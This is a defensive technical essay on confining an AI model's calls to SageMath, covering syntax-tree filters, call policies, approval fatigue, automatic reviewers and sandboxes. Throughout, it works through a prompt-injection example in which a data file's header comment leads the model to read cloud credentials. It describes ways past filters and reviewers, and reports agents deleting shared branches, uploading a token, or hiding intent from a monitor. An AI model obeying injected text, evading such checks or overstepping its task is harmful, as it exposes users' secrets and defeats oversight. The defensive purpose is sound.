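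One refused command is weak evidence of safety, though. A program can do something harmful and then return a number, so safety depends largely on whether Interpreter checks an expression before evaluating it or checks only the result. Expressions can also use variables that already exist in the session. Schrier adds that a hard enough calculation could crash the engine, and suggests running the tool within Mathematica's own time and memory limits.

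### Filtering programs by their syntax tree

Before Python runs a program, it turns the text into a *syntax tree*, a structure that records what each part of the program is. The tree for a line that opens the analyst's file is roughly:

```
Call
  function: Name 'open'
  argument: Constant 'measurements.csv'
```

A *syntax-tree filter* checks every node of this tree against a set of rules and blocks the program from running if any node breaks one. This is more precise than searching the text. In the tree, a decimal point is part of a number, so it can't be confused with an attribute, and a comment about open sets in topology can't be confused with the function `open`.

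XBP Europe's server applies such a filter to everything the model sends to evaluate_sage. Each session has its own SageMath process, which keeps variables from one call to the next. The process first translates SageMath's notation into plain Python, so that 2^3 means 8. It then builds the syntax tree, checks it, and runs the program if it passes.

The server lets a program use a name only if SageMath preloads it for mathematics, it is one of Python's safe built-in functions, or the program defined it. In version 0.6.1 the first group had about 1,900 names. Programs can't import anything, evaluate text as code, or use the double-underscore names through which Python exposes its internals. As a second layer, the server deletes many dangerous functions from the session, so they are missing even if a program gets past the filter.

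The size limits have changed a lot. An early configuration listed by Glama allowed 8,000 characters and 2,500 nodes, so it would have refused a list of three thousand numbers. Version 0.6.1 allowed 131,072 characters and 50,000 nodes. Both allowed 75 levels of nesting. An operator can use environment variables to change all three limits, permit imports or turn the filter off, so installations of the same version may accept different code.

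None of these limits controls how long a program runs, because an endless loop takes only two short lines. Version 0.6.1 stops a calculation after 30 seconds by default and restarts the process, which erases the session's variables. Running each session in its own process keeps a crash in one from affecting the others, but it doesn't protect the analyst's files.

#### From forbidden names to permitted names

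The server began with a list of forbidden names. According to an account on Socket, the documentation once stated that this filter blocked Python's modules for running programs, handling file paths and opening network connections. It blocked none of them, because its rule applied only when both the module and a particular function matched. The developers found seven other gaps at the same time.

A later version rejected forbidden functions only where a program called them, so a program could give a forbidden function a new name and call that instead. The filter now rejects a forbidden name wherever it appears.

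The developers once found seven bypasses in two days, each using a name that nobody had thought to forbid. SageMath preloads thousands of names, including some that compile code, download files or start other algebra systems. The developers therefore replaced the list of forbidden names with a list of permitted ones. If a future SageMath release adds a dangerous function, the server will refuse it until somebody reviews it. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

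#### Two requests from the curve fit

The analyst's original program would fail this filter on its first line, which imports NumPy. The model can still do the fit with SageMath's own matrices. Taking logarithms turns the curve a·e^(bx) into the straight line log a + bx, and the following program finds the best line through four measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3:

```
A = matrix([[1, 0], [1, 1], [1, 2], [1, 3]])
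v = vector([log(8.0), log(4.1), log(2.0), log(0.98)])
(A.transpose() * A).solve_right(A.transpose() * v)
```

The names matrix, vector and log are part of SageMath's preloaded mathematics, and the program defines A and v itself. Every name therefore passes. The result is about (2.09, −0.70), so a is about 8.1 and b about −0.70. (This weights the errors a little differently from a direct fit.)

Now suppose the header comment in `measurements.csv` leads the model to try to read the analyst's cloud credentials. The obvious program calls `open` on the credentials file. The filter finds `open` in the tree and rejects the program, and the server logs a warning and returns an error message. The session continues, so the model can try again.

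The filter refuses open('measurements.csv') for the same reason. It blocks the open function whatever the file is, so the model has to put the data into the program. The limits in version 0.6.1 would leave about 13 characters for each of ten thousand data points, including the characters the server adds when it wraps each number in SageMath's own number type. The data won't fit, so the model would have to spread the numbers over several calls.

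QDash, which is software for working with calibration data from quantum chips, also filters a model's Python programs by their syntax trees. Its document *Sandboxed Python Execution* describes a better way to give those programs data. QDash's ordinary code fetches the measurements and puts them in a variable called `data` before the model's program starts. As in Hardy's remedy, the program never needs permission to open files.

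QDash also permits a fixed list of imports, including SciPy's curve-fitting module, so the exponential fit would be easy there. But this rule is coarser, because permitting a module permits everything in it, and numerical libraries tend to have their own functions for reading files. Whoever writes the list has to know what each module can do beyond its usual uses.

#### The mathematics that the filter refuses

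Few projects check their restrictions as thoroughly as the SageMath server, whose developers run its filter on the examples in SageMath's documentation to measure how much legitimate code it rejects. The filter accepts 98.9% of 438,124 examples, according to Glama, and the developers repeat the measurement whenever they change the code.

The figure probably overstates how well the filter suits research. Documentation examples are short, and most illustrate one function with a small input written out in full. The analyst's program would count as a failure because it reads a data file and imports a package, as research programs often do. The filter also blocks several other features, some of which a number theorist would soon need. It removes SageMath's direct connections to PARI/GP, GAP, Magma and other engines. It also blocks searches of the online encyclopedia of integer sequences and the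 use of Cython, which mathematicians use to compile slow code so that it runs faster.

### Why the filter is a weak boundary

Python is a *dynamic* language, meaning a program can choose which function to use while it runs. It can assemble a name from pieces of text and look up the function with that name. The syntax tree contains the pieces but not the finished name, so a rule that checks the tree for certain names will miss it. The SageMath server blocks Python's usual functions for such lookups. Its developers later discovered that a standard module allowed the same lookups through functions with other names, and they had to block those too.

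A Python program can also reach much of the interpreter from a number or a matrix by following references, starting with the one to the object's type. Filters therefore forbid the attributes that expose these references. QDash's list has nine of them, but such a list can miss attributes that its writers didn't know about.

A developer also cannot delete everything dangerous, because the engine needs some of it. SageMath loads parts of itself only when a calculation requires them, so the SageMath server has to leave Python's import function in the session, although the filter stops programs from referring to it by name.

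The filter runs in the same process as the programs it checks. A program that got past the filter once could in principle change it before the next call, so the filter doesn't qualify as a reference monitor.

People who maintain language filters tend not to treat them as security boundaries. The SageMath server's documentation describes its filter as a defence against accidents and casual misuse, and names the container, a form of operating-system isolation, as the real boundary. In one test, an escaped program read every environment variable and opened connections to the outside. Apache Groovy is a programming language that runs on the Java platform, and its *Threat Model* says the maintainers expect people to find ways past its syntax-tree filter and don't treat these bypasses as vulnerabilities.

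The filter still stops most mistakes, because they use the ordinary function for the job, which the filter blocks. When the analyst carelessly asks the model to empty the old results folder through SageMath, the obvious program fails and a year of fits is not deleted. A narrow language can also catch mathematical errors. SageMath can treat an unknown name as a new symbol, so a misspelled sine function may produce a meaningless but valid-looking formula. The SageMath server's typed tools accept only names that look like variables, such as w or alpha, and report an error for the misspelling.

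Restrictions also make it easier to see what the model is trying to do. A person can understand a request for the rank of a curve at a glance, but checking a forty-line program that computes the same rank takes effort. Refusals are also informative, since a curve fit that tries to open a credentials file is worth investigating. But they aren't proof of bad intent, because the filter also rejects about one in a hundred harmless documentation examples. The server's error messages often suggest a correction, which is helpful when the model has forgotten to declare a variable but less helpful when it is deliberately trying to read a file.

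Glama recommends the plain installation for people who use their own client on their own machine, and the container for untrusted input. Both recommendations apply to the analyst, who has a private laptop and a file from a stranger. The analyst should use the container, because the filter was never meant to stop an attacker and the credentials are on the same disk.

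## Deciding which calls to allow

When the analyst's model requests a curve fit, the harness can check the request before it reaches SageMath. The rules for this check form a *policy*, which works like a function:

```
decision = policy(caller, tool, arguments, context)
```

The caller is the person or agent behind the request. The context is any other information available to the harness, such as which files the analyst has attached and which calls the model has already made. The decision is to allow the call, refuse it, or ask, which means holding the call until a person or another program approves it. Because ordinary software applies the rules, the same inputs always give the same decision, even if a header comment in measurements.csv has misled the model.

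### A policy for the curve fit

Suppose the harness offers the model two tools. The first, fit_curve, takes a file name, a type of curve and starting values. The other, sage_eval, runs any SageMath program. A short policy could be:

```
refuse  any tool   if caller is not "analyst"
allow   fit_curve  if file is in context.attached_files
                   and curve is "exponential" or "linear"
ask     sage_eval
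refuse  everything else
```

The harness goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches. The model begins with the call the analyst wanted:

```
fit_curve(file="measurements.csv", curve="exponential", start=[8, -0.7])
```

The analyst attached this file and the policy permits exponential curves, so the harness allows the call. Then the header comment leads the model to try another file:

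```
fit_curve(file="~/.aws/credentials", curve="linear", start=[1, 1])
```

Fitting a line to a credentials file would fail, but the error message could have revealed a key, because programs often quote the line of data they failed to read. The analyst never attached the file, so only the final rule matches, and the harness refuses the call. Whoever wrote the comment can influence the call's arguments but not the list of attached files.

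The rule compares file names, but a file can be a symbolic link, which points to another file. If measurements.csv were a link to the credentials, the permitted call could open them. Anthropic therefore advises developers to follow any links and check the resulting path.

Who makes a call matters little on a laptop with one user, but a lot when several people share an agent. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a smart-home agent that served an owner and guests. They combined the owner's request to read the guests' messages with a guest's instruction to open the front door. The attack was still practical against a model trained to resist prompt injection. A policy that checked who gave the instruction could have blocked the guest from opening the door.

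### When the argument is a program

The policy for sage_eval is just "ask", because the harness can't reliably tell a safe program from a harmful one by inspecting the call. One SageMath program might fit the curve, while another fits the curve and then prints the SSH key. Both reach the tool as a single string. Requiring the string to mention measurements.csv wouldn't help, because both programs mention it. Forbidding any mention of the SSH folder wouldn't be enough either, because a program can assemble that name while it runs. The practical choices are to allow every SageMath program, refuse every one, or ask each time.

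Shell commands raise the same problem. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that match the first words of a command from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One rule lets Codex view GitHub pull requests without approval, which is reasonable because the permitted subcommands only display information. But *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits any Python program. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

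Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the level at which the policy applies. A browser agent works by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks would be nearly meaningless. They cite ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where posting a comment looks different from reading one. The equivalent for SageMath is to have a sandbox check each file and network connection as the program opens it, which the harness can't do from the text of the call.

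### The right policy depends on the task

Even with well-designed tools, somebody has to decide what the rules should permit. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Because this policy depends on the request, nobody could have written it before the user typed the request.

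The user next asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent no longer needs to write anything, but it may need to read a related issue. One option is to clear the conversation and derive a new policy from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. The alternative is to revise the policy while the conversation still contains text from strangers, which could influence the revision.

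The formal definition by Ji and colleagues has the same problem. For a request *q*, *T_q* is the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, and any action outside *T_q* counts as an escalation of privilege. The definition is precise, but no harness can apply it directly because, as they note, an all-knowing "oracle" defines *T_q* and a real system often doesn't know it in advance.

It is also hard to decide which calls the analyst's requests permit. "Compare this with last year's data" doesn't name a file, and the folder may hold both an original and a corrected version. A header comment might also contain an instruction to subtract the background readings in blank.csv before fitting. That could be sound advice from the laboratory, but following it means opening a second file on a stranger's instruction.

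### Six systems compared

Several recent systems manage such policies, and they differ most in who writes the rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Organisations and users can add fixed rules that the model's policy cannot override.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) leaves the decision to the user, who grants permissions on a dashboard. Each permission combines an action, such as reading, with a set of resources, such as a folder or a range of dates. To check a call, AC4A subtracts the user's grants from what the call needs. Suppose an agent needs to read the calendar for 1–31 March, and the user has granted 1–20 March and 15–31 March. Subtracting the first grant leaves 21–31 March, and subtracting the second leaves nothing, so AC4A allows the call.

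The other four systems check more than the current call or its arguments:

- AgentGuard, from Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, can also use the agent's role and the session's history. For example, it could refuse a network request after the agent has read a private file. A central server makes the decisions, so one policy can cover agents on many machines.
- SEAgent, from Ji and colleagues, applies *mandatory access control*, in which users and programs can't override the rules. Whoever deploys it labels the agents, tools and databases. SEAgent then tracks how information passes between them and blocks or questions certain paths.
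- Haven is a convenient label for a system that Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe without naming. It analyses the tool's own code as well as the call.
- PORTICO, from Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, gives the model temporary permissions and withdraws them when a subtask ends.

| System | Who writes the policy | What it checks | When a permission ends |
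|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | Tool and arguments | When a policy update removes it |
| AC4A | The user | Whether the user's grants cover what the call needs | When the user removes it |
| AgentGuard | Users or administrators | Caller, tool, arguments, destination and history | When someone edits the rules |
| SEAgent | Whoever deploys the system | The path of information between agents and tools | No set end, since labels are fixed |
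| Haven | A source outside the system | The tool's code beforehand, and its file and network operations as they happen | After each call |
| PORTICO | Whoever writes the contract for the task | Tool, resource, effect, and whether the permission is still live | When a trusted event ends the subtask |

Haven addresses the problem that a tool may do more than its description says, which the other designs mostly assume does not happen. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes text to a file and also reports usage statistics over the network. The tool's developer runs an analysis program that finds every file or network operation the code could perform, and the tool's server sends a summary to the harness. The developer also wraps each operation in a small sandbox that receives new rules with every call. The analysis program then confirms that every operation is wrapped.

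This would be useful for a fixed tool such as fit_curve. For sage_eval, analysing the code in advance would show only that the tool can do anything, so all the protection would have to come from the wrapper. Adam and colleagues' analyser also handles only tools written in Rust, and they expect more false alarms in languages such as Python, in which SageMath and many MCP servers are written.

AC4A has a similar weakness with mathematical engines because it relies on each application to work out which resources a call needs. This is easy for a calendar application asked to delete Tuesday's meeting, but SageMath would have to predict which files an arbitrary program will open, and that is impossible in general.

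### Changing a policy during a task

Progent has the most developed answer to Christodorescu and colleagues' problem of revising a policy when strangers' text is already in the conversation. Its language model may propose a new policy after any tool call. An SMT solver then determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refuses. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts the new policy *P′* automatically only when

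*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

Suppose the current policy lets the model read up to 100 rows of measurements.csv, and the proposed one reduces the limit to 20. The solver looks for a file name and a number of rows that satisfy

```
file = "measurements.csv" and rows <= 20
and not (file = "measurements.csv" and rows <= 100)
```

The new policy allows no values that the old one forbids, so the change is a *narrowing* and takes effect at once. If the new policy instead covered every file whose name begins with "measurements", the solver could return measurements_old.csv as a counterexample, and the change would be an *expansion*, which needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

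Before any update, Progent also uses a language model to check whether the latest call is of a kind that could justify one. The model does not see the call's result, so an instruction injected into the result can affect what an update contains but not whether the check passes.

The solver can detect an expansion of permissions but not whether it is legitimate. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list includes posting a summary on Slack, while another email contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. The solver flags both because they require new permissions, and someone still has to approve the first and reject the second. The analyst would have to make the same decision about a comment requesting blank.csv and one requesting the cloud credentials.

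*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assessed an earlier version of Progent and warned that malicious tool results could cause an update to loosen the restrictions. The solver now prevents this from happening silently. The paper also objected that the guarantees are only as good as the policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. This objection still applies.

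### Making permissions expire

Suppose the analyst lets the model read last year's data file for one comparison and then moves on to something else. Under most of these systems, the model can still read that file an hour later, when a new document from a stranger might contain instructions to do so. Santos-Grueiro calls this *lingering authority*.

PORTICO's solution resembles the capabilities that Hardy favoured, with the addition of an end date. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the initial permissions, the extra ones the model may request, and the events that end them. To read last year's data, the model would then go through these steps:

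1. It requests access to the file. PORTICO checks the contract and, if the contract provides for this, issues a *handle*, a reference that is valid only for this file, action and part of the task.
2. It reads the file by presenting the handle. The file's name alone isn't enough.
3. A trusted event ends the subtask, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
4. If the model presents the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before the tool runs.

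The model can't extend or end a permission by announcing that it has finished. In Santos-Grueiro's programming tasks, the usual trusted event is a passing software test that PORTICO itself runs. A curve fit has no such natural end point, so the analyst's contract would need a different one, perhaps the analyst's next message.

Cancelling a handle doesn't undo what the model has already done with it. Any numbers the model printed remain in the conversation. If the model loaded last year's data into a SageMath session, the data stay in that session's variables until someone restarts the session. If an engine keeps variables between calls, withdrawing access to a file should therefore include restarting the session.

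PORTICO also tries to classify shell commands by the files and network addresses they mention. It either refuses commands it can't classify or holds them for approval. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that the classification covers arbitrary shell syntax, and PORTICO probably couldn't classify most SageMath programs.

### What the tests found

Only Progent and SEAgent report attack rates on standard benchmarks, including AgentDojo. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads during banking, travel, office and Slack tasks.

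| System | Test | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Success rate maintained |
| Progent | ASB, with ten kinds of agent | 70.3% | 3.9% | Success rate similar |
| SEAgent | InjecAgent and AgentDojo | Varies by test | 0% | Matched the unprotected agent on API-Bank, a separate benchmark |
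| Haven | Three programming scenarios | 3 of 3 harmful versions ran | 0 of 3 | All three harmless versions still ran |
| PORTICO | Reuse of an expired permission | 10 of 10 (same system without expiry) | 0 of 10 | Same success rate |
| AC4A | Two case studies, a game and a flight booking | No rate | No rate | No rate |
| AgentGuard | No benchmark | No rate | No rate | No rate |

Progent's impressive 1.0% attack success rate isn't evidence for monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues ran the main tests with every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the protection came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o's first policy alone, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. Automatically rejecting every expansion gave a lower rate than approving them all, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed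 the first policy and each expansion.

On ASB, most of the attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle with these attacks without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that used this knowledge stopped all of them.

Haven was tested on a much smaller scale. Adam and colleagues recorded sessions with two Claude models and replayed them under different protections. Each scenario had a harmful version and a harmless one, such as publishing a project with or without a secret key in its settings file. Haven made the right decision in all six cases, compared with five for code analysis alone and three for a fixed sandbox around the whole server. But the test supplied Haven with the right policy for each case, so it shows that Haven can enforce a good policy without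 showing that anyone can produce one when it's needed.

PORTICO's test is similar in this respect, because the same contract set the rules and determined what counted as a violation in the main experiments. The comparison with a version that never withdraws permissions is more informative. Both versions granted the same permissions at the same times and completed the same tasks, so expiry doesn't seem to have hindered the model there. Hiding options that the model can't use also seems to help. Blocked requests rose from 67 to 84 when the interface listed every option, although no forbidden action ran in either case.

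SEAgent has the lowest attack success rate, 0%, and it also improved task success by up to 10.7% in tests with several cooperating agents. But Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source and that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to. Those assumptions don't cover a model that searches a colleague's folder because its own fit failed.

None of these experiments tests a mathematical engine. AgentDojo's tools mostly take arguments that a rule can check, such as a recipient or an amount of money. The results are therefore good evidence for checking calls to fit_curve against a policy, but weak evidence for doing the same with sage_eval.

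### Asking the user

When rules can't determine whether to allow a call, most products ask the user. Claude Code originally let the model read files freely but asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, an effect called *approval fatigue*.

Most requests from a coding agent are harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% figure doesn't by itself show that users were careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for using the internet or connected tools and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files, so developers evidently take more care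 with secrets.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code doesn't reveal what an agent did while writing it, since a command that copies a key leaves no trace in the finished program.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy reliance on agents is a likelier cause than awareness itself, since people who rely on them heavily may both hear more about their failures and get tired of approval requests. The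 adjustment may have captured this reliance only in part.

The developers reported their own behaviour, and the sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other unreliable responses. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but sampling alone less easily explains the lack of a clear link between careful code review and careful approval.

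People also approve requests without thinking when the requests tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request hadn't given the user enough information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. A request to run a long SageMath program shows the code, but few analysts will read all of it.

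Wu and colleagues' results suggest that clearer approval requests could help. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which list the exact changes to each file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The reason may be only that careful people are more likely to read diffs. But a request to "delete 412 files from the results folder" is easier to judge than the code that would delete them.

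The number of permission prompts also matters. Anthropic reduced them by 84% by running Claude Code in a sandbox that let it change files in the project folder but blocked network access by default. Most actions could then run without a prompt because the sandbox limited the harm they could do.

### Automatic reviewers

Another way to ask the user fewer questions is to have a second model answer them. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, is meant to catch *overeager* actions, in which a model takes initiative the user didn't intend. Anthropic has recorded several such cases internally. In one, a model misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, a model uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

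Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives the details. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real requests from inside Anthropic, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 83% comes from only 52 overeager actions, of which the checks missed about nine, so the true share of misses could easily be 10% or 30%.

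An outside test got a far worse result. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 scenarios based on routine maintenance, such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. Some of the missed actions never reached the second model, but auto mode still missed 70% of the risky actions that did.

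The two tests measure slightly different things. Anthropic used real mistakes, while the outside test used deliberately unclear requests. Another Claude model did most of the labelling for the outside test, with some human checks. When someone asks a model to "clean up the old branches" without saying which, or the analyst asks it to clear out old results, it is often debatable whether a deletion exceeds the request. A reviewer that judges actions by the user's intent will be least reliable when that intent is unclear.

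Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that it answers approval requests that would otherwise go to the user, and that it doesn't grant Codex extra permissions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, must refuse critical ones, and can approve high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action doesn't run.

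Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After these refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At one minute per request, a person would need twelve hours to review all 720 requests, but only three minutes to review the three that Codex brought to the user.

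In synthetic tests, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run hostile code or steal data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the rate for attacks to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the missed cases too minor to matter. They also found ways to mislead Auto-review and warn against treating it as a guarantee. A model that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

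An agent can also use refusals to learn which requests are blocked, then try others. Auto-review explains each refusal so that Codex can find a safer method. This usually helps the user, but it could also help a model that is trying to get around the restriction. OpenAI therefore stops a session after repeated refusals. The same rule would make sense for calls to SageMath.

### Which decisions to leave to a person

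The case for human judgement is strongest when an action is rare, serious and hard to undo. An automatic reviewer may reasonably approve emptying the old results folder because the analyst asked for it, but only the analyst knows whether the folder holds the sole copy of a year's work. Progent's tests also support human review, since the attack rate fell to zero when a person checked the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so there was little to check. But a person reviewing policies for an experiment is probably more alert than a developer who has already answered dozens of questions that day.

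Fatigue is a good reason to ask people less often, but it doesn't show that their answers are worthless when the questions are few. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the model more often. They seem to have moved their attention from single steps to the overall direction of the work. That is sensible for a long programming task, where mistakes build up gradually, but it gives no protection against a theft that a single call completes in under a second.

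Automatic reviewers reduce the number of approval requests a person sees, but if a reviewer wrongly approves an action, nobody gets the chance to object. A short list of serious actions should therefore always go to a person. Codex's standard settings include a rule of this kind, which always requires approval for tools whose descriptions label them destructive, though the user can assign that approval to Auto-review. The rule doesn't suit a general-purpose engine well. An accurate description of sage_eval would label it destructive, so the analyst would have to approve every call, even one that only computes an integral.

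The analyst would do better to base approval requests on what a call would do. The harness could allow fit_curve on attached files, and run sage_eval without approval inside a sandbox that holds a copy of the data and has no network access. It would prompt the analyst for approval only before an action that takes effect outside the sandbox, such as sending a file or deleting something in the real results folder, and the prompt would name the files and the destination.

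Some requests, such as reading the cloud credentials during a curve fit, should be refused with no option to approve them. An intent-based reviewer might allow that request if the instruction seemed to come from the user, and so might a person. The Anthropic employee who pasted in the phishing prompt would probably have approved it too. Administrators can set requirements for OpenAI's Codex that users can't override, and Anthropic recommends fixed limits when users lack the expertise to judge an exception.

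## Running the engine in a sandbox

A harness can block a request for the cloud credentials only if it detects the request, and it often can't when the request is inside a SageMath program. But if SageMath runs in a sandbox that doesn't contain the credentials file, any program that tries to open the file gets an error, no matter how the program constructs the file's name.

Most sandboxes control *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. SageMath can invert a matrix with hardly any system calls, but it needs one to open a file. The program has finished assembling the file name by the time the kernel receives the call, so a sandbox can check names that a syntax-tree filter would miss.

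### How each layer confines SageMath

| Layer | How it confines SageMath | What SageMath still shares with the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The kernel refuses files that the account has no right to open | The kernel, the network, and files open to every account |
| Namespaces | SageMath gets its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel, and any folder placed in that view |
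| Seccomp | The kernel refuses certain system calls | The kernel, and whatever the remaining calls can reach |
| Landlock | The kernel limits SageMath to listed folders and network ports | The kernel, and the listed folders and ports |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The kernel checks operations against a profile | The kernel, and whatever the profile permits |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles most calls | The real kernel, through a much smaller set of calls |
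| Virtual machine | SageMath runs on a complete kernel of its own | The hardware, the software that runs the machine, and any shared folders |
| WebAssembly | A runtime, often a browser, runs the code without direct access to the operating system | The runtime and the functions it offers |

The oldest method is to run the engine under a separate account. Normally only the analyst's account can read the analyst's SSH key, so SageMath couldn't open it from another account. But SageMath could still use the network, and most laptops have many files that every account can read.

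*Namespaces* are a Linux feature that can hide most of the machine from a process. For example, they can limit SageMath to its own installation and processes, with no network connection. Docker and Podman use namespaces to create *containers*, which package a program with the files it needs. Bubblewrap uses them to build lighter sandboxes. In each case SageMath shares a kernel with the analyst's other programs, so a flaw in that kernel could let SageMath escape the sandbox.

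Seccomp reduces this risk by blocking system calls that the program doesn't need. A seccomp filter can check which system call a program makes, but it can't read a file name stored in the program's memory, so on its own it can't allow access to measurements.csv while blocking access to the SSH key. Landlock can, because it checks the file's location from within the kernel. Programs can use Landlock without administrator rights, which makes it convenient on a laptop. Seatbelt does a similar job on a Mac.

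gVisor and virtual machines put more between SageMath and the laptop's kernel. gVisor answers most system calls itself, which slows them down and can cause compatibility problems. In a virtual machine, a program that takes over the kernel still has to get past the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the machine. Neither protects a folder that the analyst has shared with the sandbox. If the old results folder is shared with permission to write, a program in a virtual machine can still empty it.

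WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that browsers run in the same sandbox as the scripts on web pages. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes a web application that sends the model's Python code to the user's browser, where Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, runs it. This keeps the code from damaging the server or reaching other users' data. Pyodide can install many Python packages, including the scientific library SciPy, which could fit the analyst's curve. Full SageMath is a poor match because it relies on starting other programs, which browsers don't allow.

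### Start-up times and overheads

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, compare their own Linux sandbox with several alternatives:

| Sandbox | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

The figure for Sandlock is the median of 20 runs of a trivial command on a modest workstation. Wang and Zheng also timed Docker in its usual mode, with administrator rights, and it took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The figures for the other sandboxes are rounded values for comparison, so small differences between them mean little.

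These delays add up for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. They matter less for SageMath, which often takes a second or more to start even without a sandbox. A container adds only 0.3 seconds to a curve fit, so speed alone is a weak reason for the analyst to choose a sandbox with weaker isolation.

Once a program is running, the overhead depends mainly on how many system calls it makes. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that handles many small network requests. It ran as fast under Sandlock as it did unconfined, within measurement error, and at about 76% of that speed under Docker. When Sandlock checks each network message against a list of hosts, a short exchange takes 55 microseconds instead of 20. A long algebraic calculation makes few system calls, so these sandboxes should slow it less than they slow a database.

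### A SageMath container for the curve fit

LM Studio's *sagemath-podman-sandbox* is a plugin that lets a model use SageMath inside a Podman container. (LM Studio is a desktop program for running language models.) The plugin starts a new container for each call and deletes it afterwards. The main parts of the command, rearranged and shortened, are:

```
podman run --rm -i \
  --network=none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=256m --workdir /tmp \
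  --cap-drop=all --user sage \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --cpus 1 --pids-limit 96 --memory 1g \
  sagemath/sagemath
```

The options have these effects:

- The container has no network connection.
- None of the laptop's folders appear in it. The container's own files are read-only, apart from a temporary folder held in memory.
- SageMath runs as an ordinary user called sage, without any of the special privileges that Linux can grant to a process, and programs it starts can't gain more.
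- SageMath can use one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 96 processes at most. The plugin also stops the calculation after ten seconds by default and limits how much text it can return.

The container has no access to the laptop's files, so it needs a copy of measurements.csv. The plugin sends the model's program through the container's standard input, and a developer could extend the plugin to send the copy too. If the harness saves it as measurements.csv in the temporary folder, which is also the working folder, the analyst's original program can open it. The program can also import NumPy, which the syntax-tree filter blocked.

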